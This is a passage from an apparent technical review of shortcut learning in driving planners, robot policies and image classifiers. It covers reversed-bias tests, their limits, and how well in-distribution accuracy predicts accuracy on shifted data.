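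In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined SparseDrive, an already trained planner, without retraining it. They deleted individual road users from its internal list and measured how far the plan moved. Road users that could physically affect the car had 9.5 times as much influence on average as those that could not. But in some frames, deleting an irrelevant object off the car's route moved the plan as much as deleting a relevant one. Deleting the irrelevant objects the planner relied on changed the official nuScenes scores by less than 0.1 metres, so these scores would not have revealed the reliance. The audit depends on its rule for what is irrelevant, which uses an object's type, its position and the time to a possible collision. Such a rule may class a parked bus as irrelevant even when the bus is a good reason to slow down, because people may step out from behind it.

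### Moving the scenery around a planner

Testers can reverse a cue more easily if the policy doesn't use images. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) built a planner that receives a list of objects and their positions, so they could move one object without changing the rest of the scene. The planner learned by imitating a rule-based expert in CARLA, a driving simulator. It did very well on the usual benchmarks, with a driving score of 92.4 on Bench2Drive, compared with the expert's 97.0. On a benchmark of longer routes, it beat the expert by 74.7 to 73.

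In one test, the car waits behind roadworks while traffic approaches in the other lane. The team turned the car on the spot and changed nothing else. At an angle of about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, which would have taken the car into the oncoming traffic. This happened in all four scenes they tried. In the training data, the expert had started to turn out only when the other lane was clear, so a turned car always went with a clear lane. The test reverses that cue by turning the car while traffic is approaching and it should wait.

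The roadworks themselves were also a cue. When the team reversed this cue by moving the roadworks into the opposite lane or to the side of the road, the planner still swerved as if they blocked its own lane. When the team removed the traffic cones but left the warning sign standing in the lane, the planner did not swerve, although it still needed to. Together, these results show that the planner had learnt to react to cones rather than to a blocked lane.

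When one cue is removed from a policy's inputs, the policy can start using another. Gerstenecker and colleagues did not give their planner the car's current speed because doing so had made the driving worse in early trials, as providing the car's past positions had in the *Grand Theft Auto* study. The planner seems to have used the speed limit as a substitute. With a higher limit, it planned to stop closer to a crossing pedestrian, as a faster car would have to.

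One further failure is harder to classify. A parked car is about to pull out, and the planner should slow down and let it in. It did so from a distance, but when the team placed the planner's car less than 6 metres away, it planned to drive on at 36 km/h and would have hit the other car. The planner may brake early because it relies on the arrangement of parked cars as a cue, since that arrangement is unique to this scenario. The acceleration probably has another cause. In the simulator, braking too early delays the other car, which leaves the planner in a position that the expert was never in, so it had no example of what to do there.

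All of these tests use only a few scenes. They are good evidence that the planner learnt these rules, but they don't show how often the rules cause a crash.

### Deleting pedestrians from street scenes

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six finished driving policies with edited photographs. Each original showed a pedestrian near the car's path. The team removed the pedestrian from one copy, and darkened and tinted another to look like night. To check the edits, they ran a separate detector, which found a pedestrian in all of the originals, 8.5% of the copies with the pedestrian edited out and 89.9% of the dark copies. They then compared each policy's plans for the next 2.5 seconds.

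In most of the 246 scenes from Singapore, the car was standing still, so a plan that stayed the same was usually right. The team therefore also ran every scene with the car's speed set to 4 and 8 metres per second. They counted only the cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where that person later walked, which gave 787 cases across the six policies. In 15 of them (1.9%), including the pedestrian moved the plan by at least half a metre and left at least half a metre more distance to the pedestrian.

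On a second set of photographs, from nuScenes, the results were:

| Policy | Planned distance relative to a human driver | Effect of the pedestrian relative to the effect of darkness | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian visible | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.23 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.23 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
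| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.44 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.25 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.23 | 40.5% | 36.6% |

A collision here means that the planned path meets the pedestrian's recorded path. The last two columns are nearly equal for every policy, so each policy's plan hit the pedestrian about as often whether or not the policy could see them. DiffusionDrive collides far less often than SimLingo largely because it plans to drive about a quarter as far. Its collision rate would not stay low if it drove at a normal pace.

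Deleting the pedestrian removes the intended feature, and darkening the picture varies something that should not matter much, but neither reverses a known cue. The study is therefore good evidence that these policies made little use of the pedestrian, but it doesn't identify what they used instead. Darkness may have changed the plans only because the dark pictures were unfamiliar, although three of the policies planned to drive 12% to 37% faster in them, when caution would mean driving slower. The artificial speeds have a similar weakness, since a photograph taken from a standing car doesn't match a speed of 8 metres per second. The share of avoidance was also 1.9% at the recorded speeds, but that is one case out of 53.

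Because the test is open-loop, a policy gets no credit if it would have reacted half a second later. But the human drivers had the same 2.5 seconds. On a safety scale from −1 to 1, replacing a policy's pedestrian-blind plan with the human's recorded path raised the score by 0.57, while letting the policy see the pedestrian raised it by 0.00 to 0.10. Yang and colleagues treat the 0.57 gain only as a reference, because the human's path and the policy's plan also differ for other reasons.

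### Robots that follow the camera angle instead of the instruction

Robots that take spoken or written instructions can ignore them if the picture alone is enough to identify the task. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three policies in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel, but all three tried to pick up a can of coke. The policies had trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many laboratories. In that collection, the coke task occurs only in one laboratory's data and the spoon task only in another's.

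The paper traces such failures to two properties of the collection. Each laboratory's recordings vary little, and the recordings of different laboratories hardly overlap. To see why this matters, take two equally large datasets with no tasks and no camera viewpoints in common, and suppose that task and viewpoint are unrelated within each. The link between viewpoint and task in the combined data, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

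link = 4 / (*D* + 4),

where *D* is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two datasets, measured in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each dataset, *D* is 0 and the link is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task completely. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, *D* is 8 and the link falls to one third. But the viewpoint still reveals which dataset an example comes from, and so rules out half of the tasks. More variety dilutes this information without removing it. Overlap does remove it: if the two datasets share all their tasks and viewpoints in equal proportions, the link is 0.

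Xing and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm. In training, one range of viewpoints always went with one set of object positions, and a second range with a second set. For the test, they swapped the pairs, reversing the cue. When there was little variety within the datasets or a large distance between them, policies followed the viewpoint and never succeeded. As the team increased the variety or reduced the distance, the policies first stopped going to the wrong place and only later began to succeed. But when the team raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten and gave each task its own, one policy's success on swapped pairs fell to zero.

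They repeated the test with a real arm and π0, a policy pretrained on a large amount of robot data. They fine-tuned π0 on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint. When the viewpoints were swapped, π0 succeeded in 20% of trials, and they rated its reliance on the shortcut at 0.6 on average. After they added recordings of a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, success on the original swapped pairs rose to 75% and the shortcut rating fell to 0.

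Most tests of fine-tuned robots are less specific. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, fine-tuned four pretrained robot models on eight simulated tasks, with 500 demonstrations of each. They tested them in matching scenes and in scenes with three to five unrelated objects scattered on the table. They also tried a repair, an extra training term that rewards the model for directing its attention to the robot and the relevant objects. For stacking three blocks, the success rates were:

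| Model | Matching scenes | Extra objects | Extra objects, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 90% | 52% | 81% |
| OpenVLA | 78% | 44% | 68% |
| π0.5 | 94% | 61% | 88% |
| Motus | 95% | 72% | 91% |

The extra objects did not appear in training, so the models can't have learnt to use them as a cue. The test varies the surroundings without reversing a training bias, so it shows that ordinary fine-tuning left the models easily disturbed, but not that they had learnt a particular shortcut. The objects could also have got in the robot's way, but the repaired models faced the same obstacles and their performance fell much less, so obstruction probably explains only a small part of the drop.

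Sun and colleagues also cite the models' attention as evidence. In matching scenes, the overlap between π0.5's attention and the regions a person had marked as relevant was only 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet π0.5 stacked the blocks in 94% of these scenes, so a model can do the task well despite low overlap. After the repair, the overlap was 0.93, but the extra training term had rewarded almost exactly this overlap.

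### Shortcut or unfamiliar state?

Researchers disagree about how many of these failures should be called causal confusion. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, list several versions of the problem. A driving policy that knows its own speed may learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and a policy that sees past observations may learn to repeat its last action. They also cite a study that rejected causal confusion as the explanation and attributed the problem to covariate shift, which arises because the policy's actions affect its later inputs.

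The two explanations predict different results:

| Test | If a shortcut is to blame | If unfamiliar states are to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue and retrain on the same demonstrations | The policy acts better | Little changes |
| Combine a familiar cue with the other familiar task | The policy does what the cue suggests | The errors follow no pattern |
| Create an unfamiliar state in which the cue is still right | The policy copes | The policy fails |

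The planted-cue experiments from 2019 are a test of the first kind. Both versions of each policy learned from the same demonstrations and had to cope with their own mistakes, but the version that wasn't given the previous action did better. Unfamiliar states alone can't explain that difference. They may have made it larger, because a policy that makes more errors reaches more situations the expert never met.

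In DAgger, a popular remedy for covariate shift, the policy acts, an expert gives the right action for each situation the policy reached, and the policy trains on those answers. This makes unfamiliar situations familiar, but it also supplies examples that contradict a shortcut, such as an expert braking for a pedestrian while the brake light is off. If DAgger helps, the original failures could therefore have come from either covariate shift or the shortcut.

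Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, ran the second kind of test on fine-tuned robot policies. They taught each policy two tasks, each filmed from a very different viewpoint, and then tested each task from the other's viewpoint. They also recorded how often the robot attempted the task it had learned from that viewpoint instead of the one it was instructed to do. They identified the attempted task by which of two bowls was closer to the gripper when it first closed.

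| Policy | Success, matched pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Followed the viewpoint, crossed pairs | Success, crossed pairs, after a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% | 28% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% | 26% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% | 64% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 73% |

The gap between matched and reversed scores is 70 points for π0 and 52 points for SmolVLA, but only π0's gap looks like clear evidence of a shortcut. π0 almost always went for the wrong bowl, and a policy that failed only because the combination was unfamiliar would not carry out the other task so consistently. SmolVLA never went for the wrong bowl, so its failures look much more like the result of an unfamiliar combination.

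The last column makes this less certain. The repair trains a second network to guess the task from the processed image and adjusts the image processing to prevent it from succeeding, which makes the written instruction the more dependable source. Although the repair adds no recordings of crossed pairs, SmolVLA's success on those pairs rose from 10% to 73%, so its failures must have been at least partly related to the link between viewpoint and task. A policy that mixes the two tasks could easily end up doing neither, which counts as a failure but not as following the cue. A cue-following rate of 0% therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut. The repaired scores may be somewhat too high, because Gerigk and colleagues used success on crossed pairs to choose the strength of the repair.

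The real-arm experiment with the third object is also evidence against unfamiliarity as the only cause of the failures. Success on the swapped pairs rose from 20% to 75% after the new recordings were added, even though the training data still contained none of those pairs. With the new recordings, the viewpoint no longer determined the task. However, they also added training data from both viewpoints. A control with the same number of extra recordings but only one viewpoint per object would show how much that contributed.

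None of these studies includes a full test of the third kind, although some could easily add one. The planner that drove into oncoming traffic had probably never seen its car at a 15-degree angle behind roadworks with the other lane occupied, so the situation was both misleading and new. The team could turn the car 15 degrees away from the other lane instead, which is just as unusual but was never a sign of a clear road. If the planner stayed put, the angle towards the other lane would be the cue. If it still drove off, unfamiliarity would be the better explanation. The robot arms could be tested from a third viewpoint that belongs to neither task. A policy that follows the instruction from there but not from the wrong task's viewpoint has learnt a shortcut, while one that fails from both may just be unable to handle a new viewpoint.

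## When a reversed-bias score misleads

A low reversed-bias score alone doesn't prove that a model follows the cue, as SmolVLA's results showed, and a high score can also mislead. Critics also point out that a reversed-bias test covers only one cue, that a complete reversal may never happen in real use, and that ordinary validation scores often rank models correctly.

### Scoring well by inverting the cue

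The best-documented example is VQA-CP, a dataset for visual question answering. A model sees a picture and a question about it, then picks one of more than a thousand possible answers. Many answers are easy to guess without the picture. For instance, the answer to most questions that begin "Is there a" is "yes". VQA-CP was designed to penalise such guessing. The questions in an existing dataset, VQA v2, were sorted into 65 types by their first few words. Questions with the same type and answer were then grouped, and each group was assigned at random to training or testing.

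An answer that is common for one type of question in training is therefore usually rare for that type in the test. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that the two sets of answer frequencies are roughly the inverse of each other, and they built some deliberately useless methods to exploit this. One ignores the picture, looks up the question type and draws a random answer, favouring answers that were rare in training. Another takes an ordinary trained model and always replaces its first choice with its second. The team also held out 8,000 training questions as a matched set:

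| Method | Matched, yes/no questions | Reversed, yes/no questions | Matched, all questions | Reversed, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers, training frequencies | 70.1% | 25.9% | 37.6% | 10.4% |
| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 55.4% | 83.3% | 24.4% | 31.8% |
| Ordinary model | 79.5% | 43.0% | 64.7% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary model, second choice | 44.1% | 82.4% | 30.9% | 40.6% |

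The best published method in the comparison scored 72.8% on the yes/no questions, ten points below random guessing. Discarding the ordinary model's top-ranked answer raised its overall score on the reversed-bias test.

Nobody would use these methods in practice, but researchers can end up with something similar by tuning on the test set. VQA-CP has no official validation set, and most researchers who used it tuned on the test set. The team showed the effect with a method of its own, which pairs questions with random pictures and penalises the model for still giving the right answer. Raising the penalty strength from 5 to 12 increased the overall reversed score from 51.2% to 55.4%, above every published result in the comparison. All of that gain came from yes/no and number questions. On the remaining questions, which are much harder to guess, the reversed score fell from 46.0% to 44.2%. The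 overall matched score also fell, from 59.3% to 54.2%.

Most researchers missed such losses because they retrained their methods on VQA v2 before measuring ordinary performance. Answer frequencies are more even in VQA v2, so a method that works by inverting them does less harm. The stronger penalty lowered the score by only 2.7 points on VQA v2, compared with 10.5 points on the matched set.

Here is what inversion does on the two-answer task used earlier, with 95% aligned examples in the matched set and 5% in the reversed one:

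| Imaginary model | Aligned | Conflicting | Matched | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the intended feature | 90% | 90% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Always contradicts the cue | 0% | 100% | 5.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Has some skill but leans against the cue | 60% | 98% | 61.9% | 79.0% | 96.1% |

The first model looks like the worst of the three if we judge by the reversed score alone. The matched score exposes the other two, but only if both scores come from the same trained model. If a team trains a separate copy for each test, one copy can follow the cue and score 95% on the matched set, while the other predicts the opposite of the cue and scores 95% on the reversed set. Each copy would score 50% on a balanced set.

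The objection is therefore correct about a high reversed score reported alone, but reporting all three scores for one model answers most of it. Keeping reversed validation and test data separate also prevents tuning on the test, although a designer who knows the direction of the reversal can still build it into the method. Information about the test can also leak into training by accident. Two of the VQA methods used records of where people looked in the pictures, which existed only for some training questions. The answers to those questions were distributed more like the test answers than like the other training answers. A low reversed score is harder to dismiss, because nobody has a reason to tune for one.

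### A reversed set tests only the cue it reverses

If a repaired model scores equally well on all three sets, it has probably stopped relying on the cue that the tester reversed. It may still rely on other cues, and the repair may even have increased that reliance. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces the UrbanCars dataset to study this problem. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object to its right. The model has to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background, such as an alley or a forest road, matches the type of car in 95% of training images, and so does the object, such as a stop sign or a cow. The two cues are independent, so neither matches the car in only 0.25% of the images.

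The team tried several repairs that need cue labels, and gave some of them labels for only one cue. One was group DRO. Another, subsampling, cuts every group to the size of the smallest. The published accuracies are enough to work out how the models would score on sets with either cue or both reversed, again at 95%:

| Training | Matched | Object reversed | Background reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
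| Ordinary | 98% | 84% | 80% | 34% |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 96% | 93% | 65% | 45% |
| Subsampling, object labels only | 93% | 92% | 36% | 34% |
| Group DRO, labels for both cues | 92% | 88% | 81% | 76% |

Subsampling shrank the matched-reversed gap for the object cue from 13 points to less than one, but with the background reversed, the same model scores 36%, far below the ordinary model. Testing only the object cue would therefore make the problem look solved. Subsampling discards about nine tenths of the training images here, which may account for some of the loss. But group DRO keeps them all, and its score with the background reversed still fell by about 16 points. Presumably the background became more useful to the model once the object no longer helped.

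Li and colleagues also found a cue in ImageNet that nobody had planted. Many training images in the "carton" class carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory. None of the carton images in the validation set has one. The team made a test set, ImageNet-W, by putting a similar watermark on every validation image. On this set, a standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on carton images rose by 40 points. The watermark also raised carton accuracy by 12 to 16 points for CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet, probably because CLIP's own training data contain watermarked cartons too.

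ImageNet-W is good evidence that a cue can go unnoticed in a very widely used dataset, but weaker evidence that fixing one shortcut strengthens another. The watermark's effect on carton accuracy grew from 30 to 36 points when a model was trained on images with altered textures to make it rely less on texture. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so that six-point difference amounts to three images.

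One way to find a cue that nobody has named is to ask a language model for likely candidates. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) tested repairs that do this and then remove the suggested cues from CLIP's internal features. On UrbanCars, a simple classifier got 38.7% right in the worst group with the untouched features, but only 3.2% after a repair called PRISM. A language model can suggest that trucks often appear on country roads, but it has no information about cows that someone has pasted into the pictures. Poor suggestions explain only part of the drop, though, because PRISM reached just 17.7% when given the true cues.

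Mertia and colleagues got better results by looking for pairs of training images that belong to different classes but have similar CLIP embeddings. Among all 16 million pairs of images from different classes, 18.1% shared a type of background or object, compared with 94.8% of the 986 most similar pairs. This list can be made without naming a cue, and a person could look through it in an afternoon to see what the pairs have in common.

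Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, instead look for cues in a model's mistakes. Suppose a model classifies some landbirds as waterbirds. Whatever those pictures share with pictures of real waterbirds, and whatever makes the model say "waterbird" for both, is unlikely to be the bird. The method works as follows:

1. Take held-out data, sort each class by the model's loss, and split it into a high-loss and a low-loss half. Keep the examples in each half on which the model is most confident.
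2. For each answer, collect the examples to which the model gives that answer, both rightly and wrongly.
3. Search for a small number of directions in the model's feature space that are enough to produce that answer in both cases. If the columns of a matrix *A* are these directions and *v* is an example's feature vector, the suspected shortcut is the projection *s* = *A*(*A*ᵀ*A*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*v*. A penalty keeps *s* close to *v*.
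4. Retrain the model's last layer so that it does well on the full features and badly on *s* alone.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds and from 45.6% to 83.4% on the celebrity photographs. On a set of chest X-rays grouped by race and gender, it rose from 22.0% to 75.0%, while average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 79.0%. The team used no group labels for training or for choosing the model.

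These gains don't prove that the method found the right cues, because worst-group accuracy on the X-rays also improved when the team replaced the learnt directions with random ones. Some of the benefit therefore comes from elsewhere in the procedure. The method also needs mistakes on held-out data. Using the training images barely helped on Waterbirds, because the model already classified most of them correctly. The method produces directions rather than descriptions, so a tester building a reversed-bias set would still have to look at the images that score highest on each direction and guess what they share.

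This objection is valid because a small gap between matched and reversed scores is evidence about only one cue, and none of these search methods can guarantee that a tester has found the rest. After each repair, testers can at least repeat the test for every cue they know about, reversing the cues first separately and then together. On UrbanCars, a model with ordinary training scored at least 80% with either cue reversed, but 34% with both reversed.

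### A complete reversal may never happen

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that benchmarks exaggerate the biases found in real data. They measure two things. The *magnitude* of a cue value *a*, such as a water background, is how much it changes the frequencies of the answers:

magnitude(*a*) = KL(P(answer), P(answer | cue = *a*)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The *prevalence* of bias is the share of examples whose cue value has a magnitude above a chosen threshold.

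In the usual benchmarks, every example has a strongly biased cue value, so the prevalence is 1. With a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence was only 0.08 in COCO, a large collection of photographs from the web, and 0.15 in COMPAS, a set of risk scores for convicted criminals in which the cue was race. In COCO, skateboards are associated with men, but few photographs contain a skateboard. Kuang and colleagues call examples without a strongly biased cue value *bias-neutral*, because that value is only weakly related to the answer.

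The difference matters for repairs. The team trained models on versions of Colored MNIST with different kinds of bias and tested them on balanced data:

| Bias in the training data | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Strong cue in every image | 53.4% | 64.6% |
| Strong cue in few images | 89.8% | 63.3% |
| Weak cue in few images | 91.7% | 69.7% |
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% |

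Learning from Failure gained 11 points on the kind of data that benchmarks use and lost 22 to 27 points on the others. When most examples are bias-neutral, its deliberately biased model learns to read digits, and the main model then learns too little from good examples. Shuffling patches of each image kept the biased model from learning shapes and brought the method to within a point of ordinary training on both datasets where the cue was rare.

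The claim that real biases are mild has less support. Each of the two prevalence figures describes one cue that the team picked, and other cues in the same data could be stronger. The robot recordings in Open X-Embodiment are a counterexample, since some tasks occur in only one laboratory's data. Complete reversals can also happen in use. The hypothetical delivery robot would meet one if its owners moved it to a building where people keep to the other side of the corridor. A policy that brakes when the brake light is on causes a reversal itself as soon as it starts driving.

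The objection matters when the test is used to forecast how often the model will be right, because a forecast requires the mixture of examples that the model will meet in use. Diagnosing what the model relies on doesn't require a realistic mixture, and a reversed set is just a convenient way to get many conflicting examples for that purpose.

Suppose the cue appears in 8% of cases, as in COCO, and the model gets 92% of the other cases right. Where the cue appears, let it score like the cue-reliant Model 2 from earlier, 95.6% on a matched set and 33.5% on a reversed one. In actual use, the accuracy would be

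- 0.92 × 92% + 0.08 × 95.6% = 92.3% if the cue is right 95% of the time, as in training
- 0.92 × 92% + 0.08 × 33.5% = 87.3% if the cue is wrong 95% of the time

So even a complete reversal would lower the overall score by only five points, and 33.5% would be a terrible forecast of that score. It would still correctly show that the model relies on the shortcut, and it would be a fair forecast for the people in that 8%. If the errors are collisions or missed tumours, those cases may matter more than the average.

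Reversed-bias tests are unrealistic, so a reversed score is a poor estimate of expected performance. It is also a poor basis, on its own, for choosing a repair, because the repair that does best under an extreme bias can do much worse than no repair under a mild one. A developer can measure accuracy separately on aligned, conflicting and bias-neutral examples, then weight the three results by how common each type is likely to be.

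### Matched scores often predict scores elsewhere

One objection to building a reversed set is that models that do better on matched data also do better on other data. The main evidence for this comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021), which found strong correlations between accuracy on the two kinds of data across a wide range of models. The data included satellite pictures, wildlife photographs and variants of two standard image collections. The relation is close to a straight line when the accuracies are plotted on a *probit* scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

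In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for exceptions to the usual pattern, in which accuracy on matched and shifted data rises together. They used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images whose test images come from a different hospital. They retrained the last layer of ten pretrained networks, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes over the data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly every pretrained network, longer training slightly raised accuracy on matched images and lowered it on images from the new hospital. The inverse relation became obvious when the team trained 24,000 more models with a method that pushes models to rely on different features.

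Teney and colleagues could also make the inverse relation disappear by plotting only the models trained for ten passes, with all ten starting networks in one plot. These models had similar matched scores but very different scores at the new hospital, so the points formed a vertical line. An earlier large study had reported the same vertical line and no inverse relation. Teney and colleagues conclude that such studies compared too narrow a range of models. They then tested five more datasets, this time with standard training methods, and found inverse relations of varying strength in four. On Waterbirds, for example, the checkpoints with the best matched accuracy did not do best on the shifted test.

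Matched scores still had some use on Camelyon17. Among the more varied models, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with matched accuracy and then fell. A developer could therefore use the matched score to weed out poor models, but selecting for its last few points would tend to favor models that do worse at the new hospital. An inverse relation can also have causes other than shortcuts. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to produce one.

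A positive relation may also mean that the new data don't test for the shortcut. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* derives conditions under which a change of data reveals reliance on a cue, and shows that the positive relation disappears when those conditions hold. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of them show a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. If a second hospital also X-rays its patients after treatment, its data would come from different patients and machines but contain the same cue. A model that looks for tubes would do well on those data and still miss the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

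This argument can be used to dismiss almost any positive result, so it needs independent evidence that the benchmarks hide failures. Salaudeen and colleagues provide some. They trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Over all the test images, the correlation between accuracy on data matching the training data and accuracy on the new collection was 0.86. They then used an algorithm to select test images that made the correlation as low as possible. It found 55,000 images, 77% of the total, on which the correlation was −0.60.

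An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation will tend to find one, so the team took some precautions. They used different models to choose the images and to measure the final correlation. Random subsets of the same data kept the positive relation, and subsets of the most often misclassified images had a weak one, so difficult or mislabelled images alone don't explain the result. The most convincing evidence is the size of the subset. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the search found a clearly negative relation in only 6% to 8% of the test images, so it doesn't produce large subsets in every dataset.

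The X-ray correlation of −0.60 means that models with higher matched scores tended to do worse on those images, but it doesn't measure how much worse or identify a cue. One group of lung-lining conditions was somewhat more common in the subset than in the full test set (68% against 61%), but this difference is little more than a lead for a radiologist to investigate.

The positive relation holds on many datasets, so matched accuracy is a sensible first filter, but it can't replace a reversed-bias test because the relation tends to hold only on data where the cue still works. Developers who have a reversed validation set can check the relation for their own models by plotting matched accuracy against reversed-bias accuracy. The Camelyon17 results suggest plotting every checkpoint of each training run separately, since the inverse relation disappeared when the team pooled only the finished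 models.
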